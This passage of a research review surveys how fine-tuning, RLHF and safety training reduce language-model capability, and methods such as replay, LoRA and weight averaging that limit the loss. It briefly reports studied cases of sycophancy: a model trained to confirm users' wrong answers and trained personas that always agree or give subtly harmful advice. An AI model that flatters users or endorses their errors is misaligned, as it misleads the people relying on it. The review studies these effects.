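**Model size.** Within the range of sizes people usually tune, larger models don't clearly forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry experiment on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off each time. Chen and colleagues found that SFT lowered scores by 28 to 39 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 24 to 29 for the 1-billion-parameter one, even though the larger model trained at a twentieth of the learning rate.

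Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less, but they compared models that had reached the same pretraining loss, most with 46 million parameters or fewer. They attribute the difference to spare capacity. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text has little left, so it has to overwrite something to learn. Developers now train small chat models on far more text per parameter than they once did, which may make those models more prone to forgetting than their size suggests. Learning a new style probably takes much less capacity than learning a new language, though.

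Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 with full fine-tuning, and measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming examples, the model averaged 41 per cent with full fine-tuning and 51 per cent with rank 64, where guessing would give about 33. Lower ranks generally forgot less but also learned less. With rank 256, the model learned to program as well as it did with full fine-tuning and forgot less. When the model was trained on mathematics, rank 256 gave almost no protection against forgetting. All three tests were scored by how likely the model rated each option, so they could have missed a loss of accuracy in written answers.

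*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both had learned the new task equally well, so LoRA doesn't forget less only because it learns less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues also found that LoRA forgot more, and learned less, in a model with 205 million parameters. But their comparison may have been unfair to LoRA, because they used the same low learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, and Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does.

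The results for chat models are the most relevant to style tuning, and they vary with the corpus. Training Qwen 2.5 7B on the invented news lowered its mathematics score from 50 to 24 per cent with full fine-tuning and to 44 per cent with rank-16 LoRA. Training it on biomedical documents lowered the score to 35 per cent with full fine-tuning and 39 per cent with LoRA, but LoRA did slightly worse on instruction-following. The corpus and the learning rate seem to matter at least as much as whether LoRA is used.

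## What safety and preference training cost in capability

AI companies face a similar problem on a larger scale when they train language models to be helpful and harmless. Since 2022, they and academic researchers have compared models before and after this training. The largest measured drop was about 20 points on a reading test, while other models showed no loss and some improved.

### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

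*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using SFT on example replies written by contractors and then RLHF based on the contractors' rankings of model outputs. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time, but RLHF made the model worse on several public benchmarks.

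The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
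| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

SQuAD and DROP consist of questions about a passage in the prompt, and HellaSwag involves choosing the text that best continues a description. None of the four benchmarks depends much on remembered facts.

The last column shows the effect of OpenAI's remedy. During RLHF, the team also trained the model on ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining, using eight such examples for every answer the model wrote. The full aim was to maximise

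$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right],$$

where $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective, and the third rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. With examples in the prompt, this recovered the whole loss on SQuAD and about three-quarters of the losses on DROP and translation.

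On the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength did not fully restore performance on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on the training prompts. These came from OpenAI's customers, and nearly half were requests to write something, so the penalty did little to protect reading or translation.

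Part of the DROP loss may come from the marking. The test uses an F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the reply's words that belong to the expected answer, and $R$ is the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the reply. In one question the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its twelve words match, so it scores 0.4.

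GPT-3 fine-tuned only with SFT scored 15.8 on DROP without examples. With examples it scored 35.9, slightly above the original GPT-3. It could evidently read the passages, and the examples probably helped by showing how short the answers should be. After RLHF, the losses on SQuAD and translation were nearly as large with examples as without, so answer format explains less of those losses.

Adding pretraining text to RLHF reduced its gains on TruthfulQA. The share of answers marked both true and informative was 25 per cent for the largest GPT-3, 75 per cent after RLHF, and 69 per cent after RLHF with pretraining text. For the smallest model, the figures were 19, 52 and 29 per cent. Models learn popular misconceptions from web text, so training on more of it may have brought some of them back. The gains over GPT-3 may be smaller than these figures suggest, since the TruthfulQA team found that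 automatic marking overestimated InstructGPT's truthfulness.

### Small models lost and large ones gained

A month later, a team at Anthropic reported a better outcome for its larger models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team trained models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their scores on seven tests. The small models lost a lot of accuracy, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their pretrained versions when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did.

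The team called these gains "alignment bonuses", but they disappeared when the raw model was given a few examples. Without examples, a raw model may not treat the prompt as a question to answer, so RLHF had probably made the large models better at recognising the task without teaching them anything new. The equal scores with examples are still good evidence that the large models had lost little capability.

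The large models beat the raw ones on every test except TriviaQA. That test is the only one of the seven that requires a model to write facts from memory, which makes it the most relevant to style training. A conversational reply can fail TriviaQA's string matching, so the result may reflect how the models phrased their answers.

Bai and colleagues mention two things that may have exaggerated the effect of model size. Crowdworkers had collected the preference data in conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data resembled what the large models already wrote. The team also listed the options in its multiple-choice questions, which tends to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones.

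An 8-billion-parameter model is smaller than both models that gained. But developers now train models of that size on far more text than they did in 2022, so the old threshold may not apply.

### GPT-4's exam scores

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a similar comparison for OpenAI's next large model. The pretrained model averaged 73.7 per cent on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, and the RLHF version averaged 74.0 per cent. Scores on individual exams changed a lot, with 15 falling and 13 rising. AP Microeconomics fell from 90 to 77 per cent, for example, while AP Chemistry rose from 58 to 72.

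Most of those swings are probably due to chance, since the microeconomics exam had only 30 questions. The average also gives that exam as much weight as a medical one with 1,080 questions, on which GPT-4 fell from 77.9 to 74.7 per cent. If every question counts equally, the RLHF model scored 0.2 points lower (about 8 fewer correct answers out of roughly 3,300), which is well within sampling error.

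Both versions saw worked examples from a similar exam before each question. OpenAI didn't publish the same comparison for written answers, because the way it collected them probably favoured a model trained to follow instructions. So the exam results rule out a large loss of knowledge, but they can't show whether GPT-4 stated its knowledge less reliably in conversation.

TruthfulQA scores improved greatly after RLHF. However, OpenAI hadn't checked whether the RLHF data contained any of the benchmark's questions.

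### Confidence and variety

GPT-4 did lose calibration, which the exam scores don't measure. OpenAI compared the probability that the model gave each option on a set of MMLU questions with how often that option was correct. The pretrained model was very well calibrated, and the RLHF model was much worse.

One common measure of this sorts answers into groups by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \left| \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \right|,$$

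where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and the two quantities inside the bars are the group's accuracy and its average confidence. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and assigns a probability of 0.7 to each answer. Its calibration error is zero. If training raises every probability to 0.95 but doesn't change the answers, the error becomes 0.25, while accuracy stays at 70 per cent.

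Training with rewards encourages this kind of overconfidence. Suppose a model has good reason to think that answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it will be right

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 70 per cent of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. RLHF rewards what people prefer, but they usually prefer correct answers, so the same pressure applies.

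A model that always gives its most likely answer also produces less varied text. Bai and colleagues note that RLHF typically makes a model's range of outputs much narrower. In 2025 Tiancheng Hu and colleagues argued that the alignment tax should include lost calibration and diversity as well as lost accuracy.

Ouyang and colleagues published figures that give a rough idea of the size of this effect. They measured how evenly the models divided their probability between pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun, such as "he" and "she". GPT-3's average was equivalent to a split of 79 to 21. The split was 85 to 15 after RLHF and 89 to 11 after SFT alone. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training returned it to 79 to 21.

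The SFT result suggests that style training could make a model overconfident too, although OpenAI's SFT model made 16 passes through its data, while a typical style run makes one or two. In principle, SFT doesn't push a model towards certainty, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. But a model trained on an essayist who never expresses doubt would learn to match that certainty.

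### Forgetting as the reward rises

The OpenAI and Anthropic studies used the raw pretrained model as their baseline. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares a model after RLHF with the same model after only instruction tuning, which is the fairer baseline for style training. Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT conversations, then used RLHF to make it more helpful and harmless.

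In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model scored them, and the team trained the model on the highest-scoring ones. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Someone who tested only common sense early in training would have concluded that the training was harmless.

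This is a little surprising, because the model was learning from its own recent answers, and in experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues, training on such answers prevented most forgetting. One difference is that they rewarded correct answers to well-defined tasks. A reward model's scores can keep rising as long as the model finds ways to raise them, so the training has no natural point at which it stops changing the model.

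Lin and colleagues then tried the standard protections against this loss of capability, including early stopping, LoRA, and penalties for changing the weights or the outputs. Each reduced the loss but also lowered the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise in nearly all their comparisons.

They also tried replaying pretraining text, as OpenAI had done. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. The team suggests the replayed sample was too small, at about 0.01 per cent of the original pretraining data.

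### Safety training for reasoning models

In 2025 Tiansheng Huang and colleagues took models that reason before answering and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but worse at reasoning problems, a trade-off the team called the safety tax. Models trained on examples of refusals with very little reasoning became much safer than models trained on examples with proper reasoning, but they also lost far more reasoning accuracy.

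This fits the earlier experiments in which training on one-sentence facts sharply lowered mathematics scores. A model trained to stop early on harmful requests may also stop early on algebra. Some of the safety tax in reasoning models could therefore come from the shortness of the training examples rather than their safety content. Training a control model on equally short answers to harmless questions would separate the two effects.

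### Teaching good behaviour during pretraining

Developers can also try to shape a model's behaviour before chat training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, about 1 per cent of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations. The team then asked the pretrained models what an AI assistant would do in such situations. The share of bad choices was 45 per cent without the synthetic documents and 9 per cent with them. On questions that no synthetic document covered, it was 40 per cent without them and 6 per cent with them.

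The team gave all the models the same chat training, then tested their capabilities. The table shows percentage scores on four of the seven tests and the average of all seven.

| Synthetic documents added | MMLU | ARC-Easy | PIQA | PopQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 85 | 66 | 11 | 49.3 |
| Throughout pretraining | 51 | 74 | 55 | 10 | 44.7 |
| In the last tenth of pretraining | 47 | 83 | 58 | 11 | 47.1 |
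| In a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 63 | 10 | 47.4 |

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax of 2 to 4 points and say that MMLU scores stayed largely consistent. That seems generous, because MMLU fell by 6 points in two of the three models, a fifth of what the baseline scored above guessing. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error in the questions can't explain a gap that large. PopQA is the only test of written factual recall in the table, and the baseline scored just 11 per cent on it, which left little room for a drop.

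The drop may still be unrelated to alignment. The main pretraining data came from a collection whose makers had tuned it to raise scores on MMLU, ARC-Easy and PIQA, so adding almost any other text could lower those scores. The team couldn't afford repeat runs to measure chance variation between models. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same amount of synthetic text about an unrelated subject, and the early warmth experiments were hard to interpret for the same reason.

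### A claim about width

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compares HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores across 63 pretrained models. In the Pythia family, larger models did better on HellaSwag and worse on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.989. In larger models from other families, the two scores rose together. Amin calls the negative correlation an alignment tax and attributes it to a model's width and training data.

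These models had no alignment training, so it can't have caused the pattern. The pattern looks much more like the one TruthfulQA reported in 2021, in which larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often.

The evidence about width relies mostly on a calculation in which Amin divides both scores by the model's width, the length of the vectors it uses internally. The correlation then becomes positive in all five families tested. But dividing two sets of numbers by the same growing quantity can produce a positive correlation by itself. Suppose three models score 30, 40 and 50 on one test and 26, 24 and 22 on another, a correlation of exactly −1. If their widths are in the ratio 1:2:4, the divided scores are 30, 20 and 12.5 on the first test and 26, 12 and 5.5 on the second, a correlation of +0.99.

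Amin acknowledges this problem and points to a separate measurement inside Pythia-1B. The similarity between the model's representations of reasoning prompts and truthfulness prompts fell from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output layer, and a wider output layer raised it to 0.805. This measurement avoids the division, but similarity between representations isn't accuracy, and the drop appeared in only one of the three models measured. The normalisation therefore doesn't really support the claim about width.

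The claim about data is more plausible, but also unproven. Amin found a dip in a Qwen2.5 model that doesn't appear in Qwen3 models of similar size, but concedes that Qwen's developers changed more than the data between the two generations.

### Rival explanations of the tax

Forgetting best explains the losses in reading and translation. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the losses grew steadily as RLHF continued, and OpenAI recovered most of them by also training on pretraining text during RLHF. The interference between old and new training described earlier would produce both results. Neither team tested whether the abilities were gone or only harder to elicit, but performance on DROP recovered when the prompt contained examples, which suggests that at least some of the abilities remained.

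Biases in the training data are another possible cause. In 2024 Tingchen Fu and colleagues found that scores on knowledge and reasoning tests tend to fall late in SFT, and suggested that the model picks up quirks of the instruction data. They split the data into parts, trained a separate model on each and merged the results, which reduced the loss. This fits their explanation, because each part should have different quirks that partly cancel out in the merged model. But merging might also reduce forgetting, as weight averaging did after RLHF, so either cause could explain the improvement.

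InstructGPT provides a clearer example of bias in the data. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told raters to reward humility. When asked why people should eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. The researchers think too few training prompts had contained false assumptions. Neither failure necessarily involves a loss of knowledge. Style training could easily cause the first if the corpus is hesitant, and the second if nobody in the corpus ever corrects anyone.

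Refusals can look like lost capability when a benchmark counts them as wrong answers. Before its warmth training, Llama-8B refused about 5 per cent of MedQA prompts. If a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and starts refusing 5 per cent at random, its score falls by 3.5 points, which is as large as many reported alignment taxes. But refusals can't account for InstructGPT's losses, because there is no reason to refuse to translate an ordinary French sentence, and option-likelihood scoring doesn't register refusals.

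Finally, the goals themselves may conflict. Bai and colleagues trained some reward models only on preferences about helpfulness and others only on preferences about harmlessness. Each did much worse than chance on the other kind of preference, because people often prefer a detailed answer when judging helpfulness and a refusal when judging harmlessness. Reward models trained on both kinds did well on both, and larger ones did so more easily. When the team gave harmlessness ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters and 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion.

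Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, found that steering models towards or away from one value, such as security or hedonism, often shifted others as well. They count any such shift as a tax, whether it is good or bad, so their results don't show a loss of capability.

These are conflicts between two kinds of good behaviour. Being harmless does not conflict in this way with knowing facts, such as the capital of Australia, and none of these studies found that it did.

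### Whether some cost is unavoidable

There is a simple argument that alignment must cost something. Let $C(\theta)$ be a model's capability, let $\Theta$ be all the models that a developer could build with a given budget, and let $S$ be the ones that behave acceptably. Since $S$ is part of $\Theta$,

$$\max_{\theta \in S} C(\theta) \le \max_{\theta \in \Theta} C(\theta).$$

The best acceptable model can't be more capable than the best model of any kind. If a developer also spends part of the budget on alignment, less is left for everything else.

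The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish the size of the gap, which is zero if one of the most capable models also behaves well. Real models are also far from the best possible ones, which leaves room for alignment training to improve them. Alignment training can also use little computing power. OpenAI's reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, including the added pretraining text, took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

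A stronger case for an unavoidable cost comes from how far the model has to move. Bai and colleagues found that for much of the training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$\Delta r \approx k \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

Doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence from the original model. If this divergence causes forgetting, each further improvement in behaviour causes more forgetting than the last. Small models lost the most capability, perhaps because they have less spare capacity.

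The case for blaming poor methods is that most measured capability losses shrank when the training method changed. Mixing in pretraining text removed most of InstructGPT's losses, and GPT-4's exam scores didn't fall. In experiments by Joshi, Srebro and Malach, a lower learning rate and smaller batches nearly eliminated a loss of 38.5 points. Changing the method wouldn't have removed losses that were inherent in the goal.

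The evidence suggests that poor training methods cause most of the lost accuracy, at least in large models. Models lose calibration even when training works as intended, because the rewards push them towards certainty. Capability lost to refusals is also intended if the developer wants the model to refuse. No study here shows that losing factual recall is unavoidable, but few tested this well.

### What developers publish

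Publishing scores from before and after alignment training isn't standard practice among developers. OpenAI did it for InstructGPT and GPT-4, and research teams such as Tice and colleagues still do, but the leading companies don't appear to do it routinely for their current models. Outsiders can compare the pretrained and chat versions that many developers of open models release, but the difference in scores combines the effects of instruction tuning, safety training and any other changes made between the two versions.

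The baseline before safety and preference training has also become harder to define. The pretraining in *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so even the base model had been trained on questions like those in the tests.

Comparing published results across companies is harder still. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that organisations test safety with different procedures, judges and numbers of attempts. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. A published alignment tax of one or two points may therefore be due to chance.

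### How these losses compare with those from style training

Style training and other narrow fine-tuning often reduce capability more than careful safety training does. The tests and baselines differ, so the figures below are only a rough guide.

| Training | Model | Measure | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | SQuAD, with examples | −17.8 |
| RLHF with pretraining text | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | SQuAD, with examples | +0.2 |
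| RLHF | GPT-4 | Average of 28 exams | +0.3 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI | 6.9 billion parameters | Average of seven tests | −1.9 to −4.6 |
| Warm replies | Five models, 8 billion parameters and up | Accuracy on free-text questions | −7.4 |
| Neutral chat replies | Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA, two options | −9 |
| One-sentence facts | Three models, 3 to 4 billion parameters | Average of four written tests | −35 |

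Model size probably accounts for some of the difference, but GPT-4o, one of the five models given warmth training, also lost accuracy. The training method probably matters more. OpenAI looked for capability losses during training and changed its procedure to reduce them, whereas the warmth and one-sentence experiments tested the effects of plain SFT.

The measured loss also depends on the kind of test. Most evidence for a small alignment tax comes from multiple-choice exams and reading tests. Warmth training also did little harm to most models' multiple-choice scores, but they made more errors when they had to write their answers. TriviaQA offers the closest comparison because researchers have used it to study both kinds of training. It was the only test on which Anthropic's large models did not improve, and warmth training raised the error rate on it by 4.9 points.

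## Ways to change style without losing accuracy

A model's owner can try to protect its accuracy by changing the training text, the training updates, the finished weights or the prompt. Researchers have tested most of these methods on new facts or safety data, and only a few on a change of style. Some can't be applied directly to a change of style, because they preserve the style the owner wants to replace.

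### Replaying the model's own answers

Replay mixes in training material that exercises a model's earlier behaviour, to help preserve it. OpenAI replayed pretraining text when it made InstructGPT. Shi, Kou and Zhou's method, InstructReplay, instead replays the chat model's own answers, to prevent the losses they had found after training on one-sentence facts.

Before training, the initial model answers 9,600 general instructions once each, divided equally between instruction-following, academic questions, mathematics, programming and translation. Nobody corrects the answers, because they serve as a record of how the model behaves. Each update then uses 32 of the new facts and 32 saved answers, and lowers

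$$L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_0(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t})\right)\right],$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss on the new facts, $r$ is an instruction and $z$ is the saved answer to it. $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the next-token probabilities of the initial model and the model in training. The team set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.25.

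Suppose the initial model has a 1 per cent probability of ending a letter after one sentence, and training on short facts has raised this to 60 per cent. Counting only whether the model stops, the divergence there is about 0.86, so the replay term strongly pushes the probability of stopping back down. The term is zero where the two models give the same probabilities.

Fine-tuning alone lowered scores on five general benchmarks by 28.1 points on average. With InstructReplay, the average loss was 2.4 points, and no model lost more than 4.7. The models still learned the new facts, with accuracy on questions about those facts rising by 15.5 points, compared with 15.2 without replay.

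The team also varied what they added to the training. Every version in the table after the first adds a term, always with the same weight.

| Added to the training | New facts learned (points) | Change on IFEval | Average loss on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.2 | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| KL term on the answers that state the new facts | 14.0 | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| KL term on text the initial model wrote without any request | 15.6 | −14.2 | 9.2 |
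| A public dataset's answers to general instructions, with ordinary SFT loss | 15.7 | −7.4 | 7.5 |
| The initial model's answers to the same instructions, with ordinary SFT loss | 15.0 | −4.0 | 3.1 |
| The initial model's answers, with the KL term (InstructReplay) | 15.5 | −2.6 | 2.4 |

Replacing the KL term with ordinary SFT loss on the same saved answers raised the average loss by 0.7 points. Then replacing the model's answers with the dataset's raised it by another 4.4 points. The form of the loss matters little because training on tokens sampled from the initial model pushes the trained model, on average, in the same direction as training on the full set of probabilities. An owner can therefore get most of the benefit by adding the saved answers to the training file at a quarter of the usual weight.

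The KL term did little when the team applied it to the new facts' own answers. Those answers are only a sentence long, so keeping the model close to its original behavior on them doesn't constrain how it writes a letter. That version also covered only about a tenth as many tokens, so the comparison is a little unfair.

Agreement with users follows a similar pattern. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small Gemma chat model on arithmetic conversations in which users often proposed an answer and were always right. The model became more likely to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. The team then tried to prevent this with examples in which the assistant corrects users about capital cities. Mixing these examples into the training data wasn't enough, but using them for a KL penalty looked promising. Only examples about arithmetic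 protected the model's answers on the arithmetic task, and results varied a lot between the six training runs. A style corpus in which users are never mistaken has the same gap, and replay will probably fill it only if the replayed conversations include mistaken users.

InstructReplay doubles the number of examples in each update, and the replayed text is about ten times as long as the new facts. Training on the biomedical facts still took at most 2.2 hours on one graphics processor. But the five benchmarks are similar to the replayed instructions, so the results don't show whether replay protects abilities the instructions don't cover. The team also didn't test written recall of facts the model already knew.

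### Replay when the voice should change

The owner of the essayist model wants its everyday answers to change, unlike someone who teaches a model new facts. The saved answers are in the initial model's plain voice, so replaying them would train the model to drop the essayist's voice on the requests that users make most often.

Plain replay still suits requests where the voice doesn't belong, such as programs, translations and replies in a fixed format. For everything else, the initial model could write the saved answers in the new voice, following a system prompt $s$ that describes it. The term at each position would then be

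$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_0(\cdot \mid s, r, z_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t})\right).$$

In context distillation, the initial model sees the style prompt but the model being trained doesn't, so the trained model learns to write by default the way the initial model writes when asked. The pirate experiment did much the same using ordinary SFT loss and caused little harm, but it didn't test written factual recall, so the benefit for accuracy remains an inference.

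### Letting the model write the training text

Another remedy is to have the initial model restate each training answer in its own words, then train it on the restated answers. Shi, Kou and Zhou compared this method, which they call Self-Rewrite, with others. The model gained 12.7 points and lost 11.5, which is much better than ordinary SFT and clearly worse than replay.

For style, the initial model would answer new questions plainly and then restate its answers in the new voice. It could also restate an author's text, but the result would still contain the author's beliefs and invented places. New questions are safer because the model can answer them only from what it already knows.

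A newer method has the model write during training instead of beforehand. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as teacher and student. The student sees only a question and writes an answer. The teacher sees the question and an example answer $c$, and gives a probability to each token that the student might write next. Training then reduces

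$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\right),$$

so the student moves towards what it would have written with the example in view. In practice, the team got better results with the divergence in the other direction.

They tested the idea on Qwen 2.5 7B with requests that require a software tool. The model solved 42 per cent of them unaided and all of them with the right example in its prompt. The teacher's divergence from the initial model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the examples with SFT. A model taught three skills in turn kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, but not with SFT.

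The skills were chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning, and a further experiment taught the model about natural disasters of 2025. None of these experiments taught a style. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the closest one to that, in which the teacher's prompt asked for concise reasoning and the student learned to reason more briefly without losing accuracy.

Self-distillation did worse in Shi, Kou and Zhou's comparison, where the model gained 8.5 points and lost 14.2. A teacher model given a one-sentence example probably gives short answers too, so the student model would still learn to stop early. If so, anyone using this method to change style needs examples of normal length.

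There is also some evidence that saved answers protect a model less than answers written during training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SFT on the teacher's saved answers caused more forgetting on general tests, and taught less programming, than training on answers written during the run. But that method is harder because it has to generate text throughout, and the pirate models trained safely on saved answers, so it makes sense to start with saved answers.

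### Eleven trained personas

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of these methods on voices. They gave chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and sycophantic ones. When asked where to buy steroids, the plain Llama declined in one short sentence. The poetic version also declined, but added a remark about rivers carving stone through patience.

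The team described each persona in about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered requests in that character, and the small model answered the same requests without the persona. The team then trained the small model to favour the in-character answers using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of one answer in a pair relative to the other, with a KL penalty for stability. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on them for one pass. Both stages used LoRA.

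Scores on TruthfulQA and MMLU changed little, which is encouraging. But the team scored the tests by the likelihood the model gave each answer option, and in other experiments this method missed large losses of accuracy in written answers. The personas also include one that always agrees with the user and one that gives subtly harmful advice, so a steady multiple-choice score doesn't show that every persona tells the truth in conversation.

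### Smaller and narrower updates

In Shi, Kou and Zhou's comparison, LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning, but mostly because it also learned less. LoRA learned 5.1 points and lost 13.7, while full fine-tuning learned 15.2 and lost 28.1. LoRA therefore lost more for each point learned (2.7 points against 1.8), which makes it a poor choice for teaching facts. It may be a good choice for changing style, since a voice takes fewer trainable parameters than facts do.

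LoRA doesn't always reduce the damage, though. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples. The model's SimpleQA score fell from 3.3 per cent to 0.8 with full fine-tuning and 0.7 with LoRA, and LoRA lowered its IFEval score more than full fine-tuning did.

Choosing which parameters to train may work better than limiting their number. A language model alternates attention layers, which pass information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of known and unknown facts. The model learned just 1 per cent of the unknown facts, and it still correctly answered questions about 93 per cent of the known facts held out of training, compared with 78 per cent when they trained every layer.

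They repeated this with ordinary chat examples from Alpaca.

| Training on Alpaca | Accuracy on known facts | Replies a judge preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| All layers | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| All layers, with a KL penalty | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Accuracy probably rose above its starting point because the model got better at answering questions in the expected form. Attention-only training gave most of the improvement in chat without the loss of facts, which is close to what someone with a style corpus wants. Nobody seems to have tried attention-only training on a distinctive voice, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model is small even for style tuning.

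The KL penalty in the table applies to the training text itself. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with unknown facts, a penalty of this kind cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. In the InstructReplay comparison by Shi, Kou and Zhou, a KL term on the new facts' answers had a weak effect. The tests may explain the difference, because Kaplan and colleagues tested questions of the same form as the training questions, while Shi, Kou and Zhou tested letters, programs and mathematics. A KL penalty seems to protect behaviour similar to the text where it applies. On a style corpus, it would also make the new style harder to learn, because it would penalise changes at each token.

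*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on the same mathematics, engineering, law and security data. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the models were about equally easy to trick into harmful answers. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, models trained with SFT endorsed more callous and manipulative statements than before, while models trained with a KL penalty showed no significant change. The penalty also slowed learning, and in mathematics, attacks succeeded more often with it than with plain SFT (11.5 per cent against 8.5 per cent, averaged over all amounts of training).

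Stopping training early takes no extra work and suits style fine-tuning well. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy on old facts peaked within the first two passes through the training data. A model trained on a style should have picked up most of it by then.

### Averaging the weights

An owner can also repair a model after training by averaging its weights with those of the initial model:

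$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights is especially easy with LoRA, because the weighted average of $W$ and $W + BA$ is $W + \alpha BA$. The model's owner only has to scale down $BA$, and can try several values of $\alpha$ without retraining.

Averaging had worked best in Lin and colleagues' RLHF experiments. Its effect differed from layer to layer, and using a separate $\alpha$ for each block of layers improved the results further. Averaging the lowest layers improved both the reward and the general test scores.

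Averaging a fine-tuned model with the initial model also weakens what the training taught. When Sun and colleagues did this with a safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B, its IFEval score, which training had lowered from 67 to 57, recovered to 64. Its score for refusing harmful requests, which training had raised from 57 to 97, fell to 77. Averaging therefore reversed about two-thirds of the loss on IFEval and half of the gain in safety. It might weaken a writing style in the same way, and the weaker style may not be worth having.

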